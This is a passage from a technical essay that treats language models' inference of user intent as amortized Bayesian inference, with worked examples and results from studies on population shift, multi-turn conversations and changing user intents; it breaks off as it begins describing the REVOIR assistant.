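A better design would first establish what a model does by default. *ReFormBench* (2026) describes Harness-IF, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents that observes how agents behave without a given rule and then tests rules that oppose their defaults. *ReFormBench* does something similar for formatting, using each model's unconstrained answer to a question to decide which features to ask the model to change.

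### Scale, varied data and reasoning

One reply is that larger models, more varied training data and step-by-step reasoning will remove these problems. Each helps, though for different reasons and with different limits.

Larger networks address the shortage of capacity. Using eight hidden units instead of two nearly eliminated the underreaction. When Cremer and colleagues enlarged their encoders, the amortization gap fell from 1.3 to 1.1 nats for images of digits and from 4.2 to 3.1 for images of clothing. But they measured those gaps on training images, and the larger encoder overfitted, so its inferences were noticeably worse on images it had not seen. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting an encoder's capacity so that it generalizes better.

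A large language model probably has enough capacity for most requests. It is more likely to lack examples, since many unusual instructions appear only once in its training data or not at all. Greater capacity alone can't supply those examples, and scale can also strengthen the familiar pattern. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 recalled four times as many riddles as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 but solved far fewer of the altered ones.

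Varied data addresses the shortage of examples. Small networks trained on a wide enough range of tasks learn a general solution instead of memorizing a list. Developers can also repeat rare examples to make them count for more in the loss. Saparina and Lapata's model learned to cover several readings of a request only after they repeated the ambiguous requests in its training data.

Repeating training examples can do damage if developers choose them by intent. If they include ten copies of every example in which the user wanted a shorter text, the apparent posterior for shortening after the bare phrase rises from 0.05 to 0.34, and the model becomes worse at interpreting ordinary requests. It is safer to choose examples by instruction, for instance by repeating every pair that mentions the slide, whatever the user wanted. Log loss can be minimized separately for each instruction, so this repetition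 changes the instruction's weight in training but not its correct answer. Fascendini and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on problems whose form and content conflict, but leave open whether the benefit would extend beyond riddles.

Reasoning has the strongest theoretical case because it does new computation for each request. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends reducing the amortization gap by refining the network's output for each case. In *Hybrid predictive coding*, Tscshantz, Millidge and colleagues (2023) propose that visual perception works this way, with a fast learned guess followed by slower correction. In their model, the amount of correction depends on how uncertain the first guess is, and familiar images need little.

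The results in language models are encouraging but uneven. The table compares two versions of Qwen3-235B on the English half of *Inverse IFEval*.

| Type of request | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong answers | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Unconventional formatting | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Deliberate errors in the text | 35.7 | 56.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions with no correct option | 34.8 | 5.9 |
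| All eight types | 40.3 | 54.2 |

Reasoning helped more than size did. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 49.2 with reasoning, ahead of the 235-billion-parameter version without it. But reasoning made the model much worse on the faulty multiple-choice question, in both languages. This is also the only row where the user does not state the unusual wish. Someone who sends a multiple-choice question normally wants one of the options, so a model that picks the closest one may be following a sensible prior instead of ignoring clear instructions.

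Other tests show the same partial improvement. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did substantially better than its predecessors on many of McCoy and colleagues' tasks but was still sensitive to probability in the same way. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the strongest of 11 models solved 25 classic puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse on 149 variants. Prompts that asked for structured thinking reliably helped but did not close the gap. On the simplified puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, reasoning models still gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. *Strategy-Induct* gave models a written strategy for the shift cipher, which helped most with uncommon shifts, although GPT-4o got worse.

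Most of these reasoning tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have generally done better. The riddle scores are more recent, but Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their nine models used extended reasoning. They explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on their default settings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusually high score may be partly due to reasoning they did not see.

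Reasoning may also miss some cases. In the slide example, the square-root mapping gives 0.45 to error-fixing and 0.42 to shortening, so a model that reasons longer or asks a question when the probabilities are close would probably recover. But suppose an intent starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and the user's words are 10,000 times likelier under it. The exact posterior is again 0.91, while the square-root mapping gives the intent 0.09 and something else 0.91. A model that reserves its effort for uncertain cases would then answer without reasoning longer or asking.

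Even when the model reasons, it usually has to check its first reading with the same network that produced it. The refinement step in Tschantz and colleagues' model compares the first guess with the data through a separate set of predictions, which can expose an error. A language model that underestimates how strongly "it has to fit on one slide" points to shortening may make the same mistake when it reasons further. If the user wrote only "clean up this paragraph", more reasoning can't help, because 0.05 was already the right probability.

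## Users unlike those in the training data

A probability of 0.05 for shortening is right only for users who resemble those in the training data. Suppose a company puts the same model into presentation software, where 10% of users want errors fixed, 20% want a new style and 70% want a shorter text. Users with a given intent still phrase their requests the way they did in the training data.

| Intent | New prior | Likelihood of "clean up this paragraph" | Prior × likelihood | Correct posterior | Model's posterior |
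|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix errors | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Rewrite the style | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Shorten the text | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

The model still corrects the errors, which now suits only 20% of the people who write the phrase, down from 73%. If a clarifying question has a loss of 0.3, the model should ask one, because even the best guess, a shorter text, would be wrong for 44% of these users. Instead, it answers without asking because it estimates only a 27% chance that its guess is wrong.

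Population shift can take three forms:

- The prior changes. Users want the same things at different frequencies, as in the presentation software.
- The wording changes. Suppose that in some office "clean up" is the usual way to ask for cuts, so 90% of those who want a shorter text write it instead of 20%. Even if the intents are as common as in the original data, the correct posterior for shortening rises from 0.05 to 0.19.
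- New intents appear. Users want something that nobody in the training data wanted, such as speaker notes made from the paragraph.

### Replacing the prior

If only the prior has changed, we can calculate the correct posterior from the old one:

P_new(θ | x) = r(θ) P_old(θ | x) / Σ r(θ′) P_old(θ′ | x), where r(θ) = P_new(θ) / P_old(θ) and the sum runs over every intent θ′.

The likelihood does not appear because the old posterior already contains it. For the presentation software, r is 1/6 for error-fixing, 2/3 for a new style and 7 for shortening. Multiplying the old posterior by these ratios gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.34, and dividing by their total gives 0.20, 0.24 and 0.56, as in the table.

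*PriorGuide* (Yang, Rissanen and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in simulation-based inference, where scientists draw parameters θ from a prior, run a simulator to produce data x, and train a network to infer a posterior over θ from x. Yang and colleagues took networks trained on broad priors and tested them on much narrower ones. In six problems, a classifier could tell the unadjusted network's samples from correct ones with 73 to 100% accuracy, where 50% is chance. When they steered the same network towards the new prior as it generated samples, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 51 and 72%. The correction is approximate, and with a milder change of prior it slightly worsened the results on one problem, a model of how people combine sight and sound. *Spectra* (Zhao, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction that is exact for certain mathematical forms of r, apart from errors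 in the network itself.

The change is even easier with explicit inference, because the prior is one column of a table and we can replace it without changing the likelihoods.

An instruction-tuned model has no such column, because its weights mix the prior with the likelihood, and nobody has a list of how often each intent occurs in the training data from which to calculate r. Its response probabilities can't replace a posterior either, because two posteriors can give the same response probability but require different adjustments. A light correction has a probability of 0.70 under the true posterior, but also under one with 0.78 on error-fixing and 0.22 on shortening. For the presentation software, the formula would lower that 0.70 to 0.23 if the model started from the true posterior, but to 0.07 if it started from the other one.

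A model that named an intent before each response would be easier to correct, since Yang and colleagues show that the same ratio works on joint samples of a hidden variable and a prediction. But Zhao and colleagues note that reweighting becomes inefficient when the new posterior gives high probability to regions where the old samples are rare. If we drew 20 intents from the old posterior, there would be a 37% chance that none of them was shortening, and reweighting cannot restore an intent that is missing from the sample. Reweighting can also magnify small errors. A network that gave shortening a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.05, and split the rest in about the right proportions, would have an excess log loss of only 0.015 nats on its original users. After reweighting, it would give shortening about 0.33 instead of 0.56.

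A change of wording is harder to correct for because the correction requires a likelihood ratio, P_new(x | θ) / P_old(x | θ), which differs from one instruction to the next. The formula is undefined for a new intent because the denominator of r(θ) is zero. Both *PriorGuide* and *Spectra* require the new prior to stay within the range the training prior covers.

### Data unlike the simulations

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard family of sampling methods for explicit Bayesian inference, starts afresh on each dataset and evaluates the prior and the likelihood as it goes. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software for amortized inference, compares how MCMC and trained networks fail. A converged MCMC sampler returns the posterior for the assumed model, even when that model describes reality badly. When a network receives data unlike its training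 simulations, its output can deviate from that posterior and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model.

The presentation software is a fairly benign case because the model's inference was exact, but for the wrong population. If a user's phrasing was rare in the training data, a model could produce an answer that wouldn't be right for any population.

Kühmichel and colleagues recommend using the network's learned features to check whether real data look typical of the training simulations. Such a check could flag unfamiliar phrasing, but it would probably miss the change of prior in the presentation software, because "clean up this paragraph" is a familiar instruction. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, likewise warn that data can look typical even when the simulator gets the process that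 produced them wrong.

Another approach is to train the network on real data whose true parameters nobody knows. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, do this by rearranging Bayes' rule:

P(x) = P(x | θ) P(θ) / P(θ | x).

The left side does not contain θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. For the original users, 0.30/0.73, 0.09/0.22 and 0.02/0.05 are all about 0.41, the share of users who write the phrase. If we use the prior for the presentation software but keep the model's old posterior, the three ratios are roughly 0.07, 0.3 and 3. Because they differ, we can tell that the posterior is wrong without knowing what any of these users wanted. The self-consistency loss is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio across values of θ, and training reduces it alongside the usual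 loss on simulated pairs.

In a test with ten unknown averages, Mishra and colleagues trained a network on 1,024 simulated pairs in which the averages were centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary network failed completely on observations centred on 2 or more. Adding the self-consistency loss on 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 kept the posterior almost exact, even for observations well beyond 3. Using as few as four unlabelled observations clearly improved the results.

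They also modelled yearly changes in air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States and compared the networks with Stan, a program that runs MCMC. The table gives the average distance between each network's posterior and Stan's, measured by how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other.

| Training | Dependence on the previous year | Size of the noise |
|---|---|---|
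| Simulations only | 0.161 | 0.304 |
| Plus unlabelled data from 4 countries | 0.070 | 0.282 |
| Plus unlabelled data from 8 countries | 0.054 | 0.170 |
| Plus unlabelled data from all 15 countries | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The near-perfect result in the last row is weak evidence of how the network would perform on new data, because it had trained on every country in the test. With four countries, the noise estimate hardly improved.

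The main obstacle for language models is that self-consistency makes a network agree with whatever prior and likelihood someone supplies. It would not reveal that 70% of users want a shorter text. Nobody can write down the likelihood of every instruction either, so the network would have to learn the likelihood too, and the self-consistency loss alone would no longer determine the right answer. For example, a network that assigned each instruction the same probability under every intent, and so never updated its prior, would be perfectly self-consistent. Mishra and colleagues rely on the usual training loss to exclude such solutions. With a learned likelihood, they still found clear gains, but larger errors than with a known one.

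O'Callaghan and colleagues got worse results from self-consistency with a learned likelihood. The method was badly overconfident in all four of their tasks, each with 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabelled observations. In one task, only the prior changed. The network had learned from simulated stars typical of our galaxy, and the test stars came from a stream poor in heavy elements. The ordinary network scored −0.29 for calibration and the self-consistent one −0.49, where zero is ideal and negative values mean overconfidence. Two versions of their own method, which learns how much noise to add to the simulator's output, scored 0.01 and 0.02. But they acknowledge that, without information about the true parameters, every such method depends on an assumption about how reality differs from the simulator.

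The same ambiguity affects instructions. In the presentation software, the share of users who write "clean up this paragraph" falls from 41% to 25%. A developer could notice the drop without knowing what anyone wanted. But the share would also fall if users wanted the same things as before and worded their requests differently.

### Real users

In medical advice, much can depend on who describes the problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK participants scenarios written by doctors. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

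Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that these people had, and chose the right course of action about as often as they did.

Part of this loss happened before users received the models' advice, since the responses included a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations. The rest happened afterwards, when users left correct suggestions out of their final answers, and is unrelated to inferring what a user means. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more symptoms later.

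Missing symptoms would also hamper exact inference, so the problem is partly a lack of evidence. But a model could make it worse by misinterpreting what users leave out. A doctor writing up a severe headache would mention a stiff neck if the patient had one, so its absence from the notes is evidence against meningitis. A patient may not know that it matters, so a model that interpreted the patient's omission in the same way would be using the wrong likelihood. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that two users who described a bleed around the brain in very similar words received opposite advice, one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models date from 2024, and the participants were describing symptoms they had read about, not felt.

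Studies of dialect come closer to isolating the effect of wording, because they keep the question the same. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested several models on questions in standard English and in other varieties. Average accuracy was lower in the other varieties. Among questions that a model answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell most for Singaporean and African American English, by 5 to 16 percentage points on a reading test and 7 to 20 on a broad exam. Those figures overstate the effect of dialect, because some of the correct answers used to select the questions will have been lucky, and almost any rewording would lower the score. The lower average over all questions does not have this problem. Singaporean English, which caused the largest falls, was also the variety to which a separate language model assigned the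 lowest probability, as we would expect if unfamiliarity lowers accuracy.

*Lost in Translation* (2026) measured the quality of responses to non-native English. Its 190,911 prompts asked for help with writing and varied in fluency but not in meaning. Across 34 open models, each additional point of fluency on a four-point scale was associated with a 0.04 to 0.14 point increase in response quality on a five-point scale. This small but consistent effect came more from vocabulary and the development of ideas in the prompt than from surface mistakes. The models also mirrored the prompt's style.

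A fluent writer who uses plain words may well want plain prose back, so mirroring their style could be a reasonable inference. It could be a mistake for a non-native speaker, who may use the same words because they know no others and may be asking for help to get beyond them. *Lost in Translation* does not establish that the models infer intent this way, but a mapping learned mostly from fluent writers would produce the same pattern.

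Developers often test assistants with language models that play the user, and these tests can hide a population shift. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations overestimated the assistant's performance on moderately difficult tasks, underestimated it on hard ones, and were least accurate for speakers of African American and Indian English. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators and found that the simulators made the tasks easier and gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

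Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with simulated patients, who named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants. The simulated patients' performance on a scenario also didn't predict how well people would do on it. This weakens some of the evidence about inferring users' preferences, because the studies by Qiu and colleagues (flight booking), Misra and colleagues (edits) and Dutta and colleagues (clarifying questions) relied mainly or wholly on simulated users.

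### Working out which population a user belongs to

A developer can also train one model on many populations and have it infer the user's population from context, such as the user's earlier requests or a system prompt (the developer's standing description of the assistant's job). If c is this context, the target posterior is P(θ | x, c) instead of P(θ | x). Kühmichel and colleagues describe the same step for scientific models, where the network trains on many priors and receives a description of the prior as an extra input.

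Even one earlier request can greatly improve the model's estimate of what a user wants. Suppose half of its users come from the original population and half from the presentation software. If the model can't tell which group a user belongs to, the correct posterior for shortening after "clean up this paragraph" is 0.24. Now suppose the user's one earlier request was clearly for a shorter text. Such a request is seven times as likely to come from someone using the presentation software. If a person's requests are otherwise unrelated, the posterior for shortening rises to 0.46, close to the 0.56 that would be correct if the model knew the user's group.

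The apparent shift then becomes one more thing to infer, and the original argument for amortized inference applies again. This is a good reply for populations that the training data cover, but it does not guarantee that a network will use the context well. Yang and colleagues also tested a network that had trained on many priors and received the new one as an input. With the narrow priors, it did better than the unadjusted network on five of the six problems, but the classifier could still pick out its samples with 56 to 92% accuracy. The dialect results suggest the same problem, since a question in Singaporean English reveals something about who is asking, yet the models still did worse on it.

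In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a person's history helps a model infer their intent. They trained small language models to infer why a reader had highlighted a passage, what a character in a scripted dialogue meant by a line, and why someone had posted on the Chinese social network Weibo. Each person had a library of earlier examples labelled with their intent. The model could answer directly, or first write down one or more possible intents and retrieve similar examples from the library. Training rewarded correct answers and taught the model when retrieval was worthwhile.

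The table shows how often the trained four-billion-parameter model named the right intent. In the last row, the researchers counted an answer as correct if the model got it right either with or without the history.

| Use of history | Highlighted passages | Scripted dialogue | Weibo posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Always | 45.4% | 66.9% | 77.2% |
| When the model chooses | 51.5% | 69.7% | 79.6% |
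| Right by either route | 57.5% | 76.5% | 85.6% |

Retrieving history raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points when the model chose when to do it, but retrieving it every time lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. An exact Bayesian would not lose accuracy on average from extra evidence, because it would give unhelpful evidence no weight. The trained model evidently gave some unhelpful history too much weight. In one case, where a character's earlier lines were mostly denials, the model mistook the advice "Just do nothing" for opposition. The comparison is slightly biased against constant retrieval, though, because the model had learned to retrieve only some of the time.

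Larger models without this training gained more from history. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 46.3% to 67.7% on the Weibo posts when it always retrieved earlier examples. These examples may have helped partly by showing how the annotators used their seven categories, which another person's examples could also have done. The trained model had already learned the categories, and it gained only 4 points from choosing when to retrieve.

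Liu and colleagues measured whether the model named the right intent, but not whether an assistant would then give a better response. They also had labelled histories, whereas an ordinary assistant has only old conversations in which it may have misunderstood the user. Their test examples came from the same pool of people as the training examples, so the gains do not show how the model would handle a new population. A first-time user has no history to retrieve, and if the training data also lack people like them, the model has little evidence of their intent beyond the words of the request.

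## Intent that emerges or changes during a conversation

The Bayesian account assumes that a user writes with one fixed intent. In the flight-booking task, for example, each simulated user kept the same preferences through all five rounds. A real user may reveal a fixed intent piece by piece or change their mind during the conversation.

Bayes' rule handles the first case without any addition. The posterior after one message becomes the prior for the next, and the final posterior is the same as if the user had written everything at once. If the intent can change, the model also needs P(θ₂ | θ₁), the probability that a user who wanted θ₁ at the first message wants θ₂ at the second:

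P(θ₂ | x₁, x₂) ∝ P(x₂ | θ₂) Σ P(θ₂ | θ₁) P(θ₁ | x₁), with the sum running over θ₁.

Suppose a user writes "clean up this paragraph" and then "it's too long", and that someone who now wants a shorter text is 30 times as likely as anyone else to send the second message. When intents can change, assume that one user in five reconsiders between messages and is then equally likely to want any of the three edits. The table gives the resulting probability that the user wants a shorter text. Its second row starts from a much clearer first message, which makes the probability that the user wants a shorter text only 0.001 before the follow-up.

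| First message | Intent cannot change | Intent can change |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up this paragraph" | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| "Fix the typos and change nothing else" | 0.03 | 0.68 |

If intents are fixed, the clear first message outweighs the second. If they can change, every intent keeps a probability of at least 0.067 before the second message, whatever the user said earlier, so new evidence can still make a different intent the most likely one. But allowing for change also makes earlier evidence count for less. If a user's first message put a probability of 0.999 on shortening and the next one was uninformative, that probability would fall to 0.87. A model that overestimates how often intents change will drop requirements that still apply.

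The log-loss argument also covers changing intents, because θ can stand for the whole sequence of a user's intents. The network then has to learn from its training data how often and when people change their minds.

### Learning when a source switches

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested whether networks can learn to predict sequences whose source changes without notice. In sequences of 256 coin tosses, the coin was replaced at unmarked points by one with a different bias. After 20 heads and then five tails, the standard estimate for a single coin gives heads a probability of 20.5/26, or 0.79. If the coin is known to have changed after the twentieth toss, the estimate is 0.5/6, or 0.08. When the switching points are unknown, an exact Bayesian predictor averages over the possibilities.

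Genewein and colleagues used two exact algorithms as standards. Partition tree weighting assumes that a sequence switches at its midpoint with probability one half, that each half does the same at its own midpoint, and so on. The other, LIN, uses a different prior and averages over every way of dividing the sequence into segments. They trained several kinds of recurrent network and a transformer on sequences from one prior at a time, then measured each network's excess log loss relative to a predictor given every switching point and every bias.

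On 10,000 new sequences from the training distribution, the best of ten training runs for each type of network came close to the exact algorithm, although the simplest recurrent network was slightly worse on the midpoint sequences. On LIN's sequences, every run of every network matched LIN almost exactly. When switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned when to expect them and did as well as a predictor that was told about each switch.

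The networks had learned particular assumptions about change that might not hold for other sequences. On sequences with segments of random length, networks trained on LIN's prior did about as well as LIN. Those trained on the midpoint prior were slightly more robust than the exact midpoint algorithm, but networks that had matched that algorithm more closely in training were less robust.

On sequences longer than those used in training, up to 4,096 tosses, every network also fell further behind the exact algorithm in accuracy as the length grew, though none failed completely. Genewein and colleagues call this a signature of learned amortized inference. Part of the decline occurs because the likely switching points under the midpoint prior depend on the total length, so longer sequences also switch in unfamiliar places. If language models behave similarly, they should track changes of intent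 less accurately in conversations longer than those they trained on.

### A fixed request in several pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what should be an easy case, where the user's intent never changes. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a language model simulating the user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

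Across six kinds of task and 15 models, revealing the request in pieces over a conversation lowered scores by an average of 39% relative to giving the full instruction at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their full-instruction performance, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop.

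Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but far less reliably. Lowering the sampling temperature to zero barely helped.

Another comparison shows that the earlier conversation lowers the score. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave the request in pieces, 76.6 when the user also repeated every piece in a final message, and 90.9 when it received the same list without the earlier conversation. For a user with a fixed intent, exact inference would have given the same posterior in all three cases.

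Premature answers may be part of the cause. On programming and arithmetic tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the harm. A correct answer ended the conversation, so a successful first attempt could count as late only because nothing followed it.

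Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reply that the models haven't lost any ability. They separate performance into inferring the intent from the conversation and carrying out the task once the intent is known, and they attribute the failures to the first. They argue that guessing early is rational for a model trained to be helpful, but that the guess suits an average user, while individuals express themselves in their own ways. They argue that a larger model would only learn the average user better.

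Liu and colleagues support their argument by citing a performance loss of about 60% that stays constant across models. In Laban and colleagues' results, however, models kept roughly 60% of their performance, and the share ranged from 51 to 66%. Liu and colleagues also argue that users leave out information that no model could recover. Missing information can explain a bad early reply but not a bad final one, because by then the user has supplied all of it.

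The argument about what users leave unsaid is more persuasive. The simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumption and went on to the next detail instead. Most real users would probably object at least sometimes, so the lack of an objection is normally evidence that the assumption was right. A model that interprets silence this way may be making an inference that is sound for ordinary users but fails for these simulated ones.

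To remedy this, Liu and colleagues put a second model, the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. The Mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction, using written guidelines about how the user communicates. Another model derives these guidelines by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. One guideline is that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. Liu and colleagues report that the Mediator recovers much of the lost performance across several models. But the assistant also no longer sees its own earlier replies, and this alone might account for some of the gain.

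### Revised and rejected requirements

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) compared fixed and changing intents directly in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. In their conversations, a simulated user could reveal a detail, revise one, or switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding it. Every conversation ended with a problem from an existing benchmark, so the benchmark's original answer still applied.

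On arithmetic, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0% with the full problem in one message, 96.0% after two reveals, 97.0% after two revisions and 87.5% after two switches. It scored 80.5% when a conversation had two reveals, two revisions and two switches. When GPT-5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two reveals and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches.

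Much of the drop in accuracy after a user changes intent comes from the model losing track of the current intent. On database queries, GPT-5.5 scored 80% when given the request in a single message and 65% when the user changed intent during the conversation. Restating the current intent at every turn raised the lower score to 75%. The remaining five-point gap suggests that old context can interfere even when the model has been given the right intent.

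In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a user proposes a change and then rejects it. They built 414 tasks in programming, arithmetic, database queries and calls to software tools. In one, a chef buys four bags of onions, and the user later suggests two instead. The user then either accepts the change, which halves the cost, or rejects it, which leaves the answer unchanged. A neutral version replaces the proposal and decision with two clarifying questions. The table gives average accuracy for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

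| How the user presents the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 91.73% |
| In pieces, without interruption | 55.43% |
| In pieces, with clarifying questions | 51.00% |
| In pieces, with an accepted change | 49.88% |
| In pieces, with a rejected change | 47.37% |

Compared with the uninterrupted conversation, an accepted change lowered accuracy by 5.55 points and a rejected one by 8.06. More than half of each drop may come from the two extra exchanges, since neutral questions lowered accuracy by 4.43 points. Four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 20.77 points in the four models shown in the main test of longer conversations, while four neutral interruptions lowered it by 8.13.

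Chen and colleagues then looked at tasks that a model got right without interruption but wrong when the conversation included a proposed change. The rejected value appeared in 60% of these errors when the user had rejected the change, and the replaced value appeared in 31% when the user had accepted it. In one case, the user rejected raising a worker's pay per task from $0.80 to $0.90, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway. Chen and colleagues conclude that models treat requirements as still in force because someone mentioned them. Their check also counted values that appeared only in an explanation, so not every case is a clear example of this.

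A bias towards recent information would explain why rejected changes do more harm than accepted ones. A model that always adopted the last value mentioned would be right after an accepted change and wrong after a rejected one. In terms of the two-turn example, such a model gives old evidence too little weight. Models also make the opposite error. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, kept a car payment at 20% of a pay cheque after the user had accepted 21%.

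To train models to follow the requirements that apply, Chen and colleagues use two copies of the same model:

1. The teacher, which stays fixed, receives the complete task in one message. If the user accepted the change, this message contains the new requirement. If the user rejected it, it contains the old one.
2. The student takes part in the full conversation and writes the final answer.
3. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

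Across four smaller models, the method raised average accuracy from 40.31% to 51.12%, compared with 47.39% for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. But it helped less with changes in intent. Accuracy rose by 13 points in uninterrupted conversations and by only 7 after a rejection, so the gap between them widened from 15 to 21 points.

### The model's own replies as evidence

In a conversation, a model can also treat its own earlier replies, which remain in its context, as evidence about the user. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it predicts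 the prize with certainty, as if the expert had chosen, although the correct probability is one half.

The correct calculation leaves out one factor. After an action a and an observation o, the two posteriors are

- for an expert's action, P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
- for the model's own action, P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks a as an intervention, so only the consequences of a are evidence about θ. In a simulation with five levers, a model that treated its own choices as if an expert had made them tended to repeat them, and it settled on the wrong lever in two of the three runs shown. When it correctly treated them as interventions, it came to favour the best lever in all three.

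Suppose a model answers "clean up this paragraph" with a light correction, and the user adds "it's for the annual report", which is equally likely under every intent. The correct posterior does not change. But if the model treats its own reply as if it were written by someone who knew the intent, the probability that the user wants errors fixed rises from 0.73 to 0.94, and the probability that they want the paragraph shortened falls from 0.05 to zero. The latter would then stay at zero even if the user said "it's too long".

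Whether a language model treats its own earlier replies as evidence about the user's intent should depend on who wrote the replies in its training data. This is inferred from the mathematics, not from experiments. If the writers knew more about the user's intent than the conversation reveals, their replies are evidence about it, and a network will learn to treat replies as evidence. If annotators only guessed from the same conversation, their replies add no evidence, and a perfectly fitted network would not treat its own replies as evidence either. Pretraining text comes largely from people who knew their own purposes, so a tuned model could have learned either habit. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is small when the user's messages are informative.

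Self-delusion could explain why a premature assumption persists, but not why the model makes the first one in a conversation. At that point the model has no earlier replies, and it has answered when it could have asked. GPT-4o's lower score when a complete list followed a conversation fits this explanation. So does an example in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), in which a user asked a model to replace one plotting method with another. The model carried over a setting from its earlier code that caused a bug, but wrote correct code when that earlier reply was removed from its context.

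Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took 2,973 conversations in which users had revealed a request in pieces, replaced every earlier reply by the model with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain about a seventh the size of the average drop that receiving requests in pieces had caused across the five models. Scores rose by 0.223 on calls to software tools but fell by 0.133 on programming. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51% of the wrong answers and made 15% of the right ones wrong.

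The small average gain suggests that self-delusion is not the main cause of the loss, but the test doesn't isolate it. Deleting a reply removes useful work, such as code the model could have built on, as well as any false evidence about the user. A proper test would keep the text and make the model ignore only what it seems to imply about the intent. A gain doesn't prove self-delusion either, because a model may copy its earlier mistakes without concluding anything about what the user wants. Some confusion also arises without any earlier replies. When Chen and colleagues put a task, a proposed change and its rejection into a single message, accuracy still fell by 7.52 points.

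In Ortega and colleagues' training method, an expert corrects the model's own actions. The method can't rely on recorded conversations, because there each expert reply follows from the expert's own previous reply rather than the model's. Chen and colleagues' training comes close to this method, since the student's replies stay in the conversation and the teacher knows which requirements apply. We would expect its gains in uninterrupted conversations if it had reduced self-delusion, but practice at combining scattered details could produce the same gains.

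## Explicit inference at the time of the request

A mapping fixed in training can be wrong about a rare intent, an unfamiliar population or a user who changes their mind. One remedy is to infer intent explicitly for each request. A language model suggests a few plausible intents, and the assistant uses the weights given to those intents to decide whether to act or ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in September 2026, uses this approach to build REVOIR, an assistant that needs no training of its own.

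### From candidate intents to a decision

At each turn, REVOIR goes through four steps.

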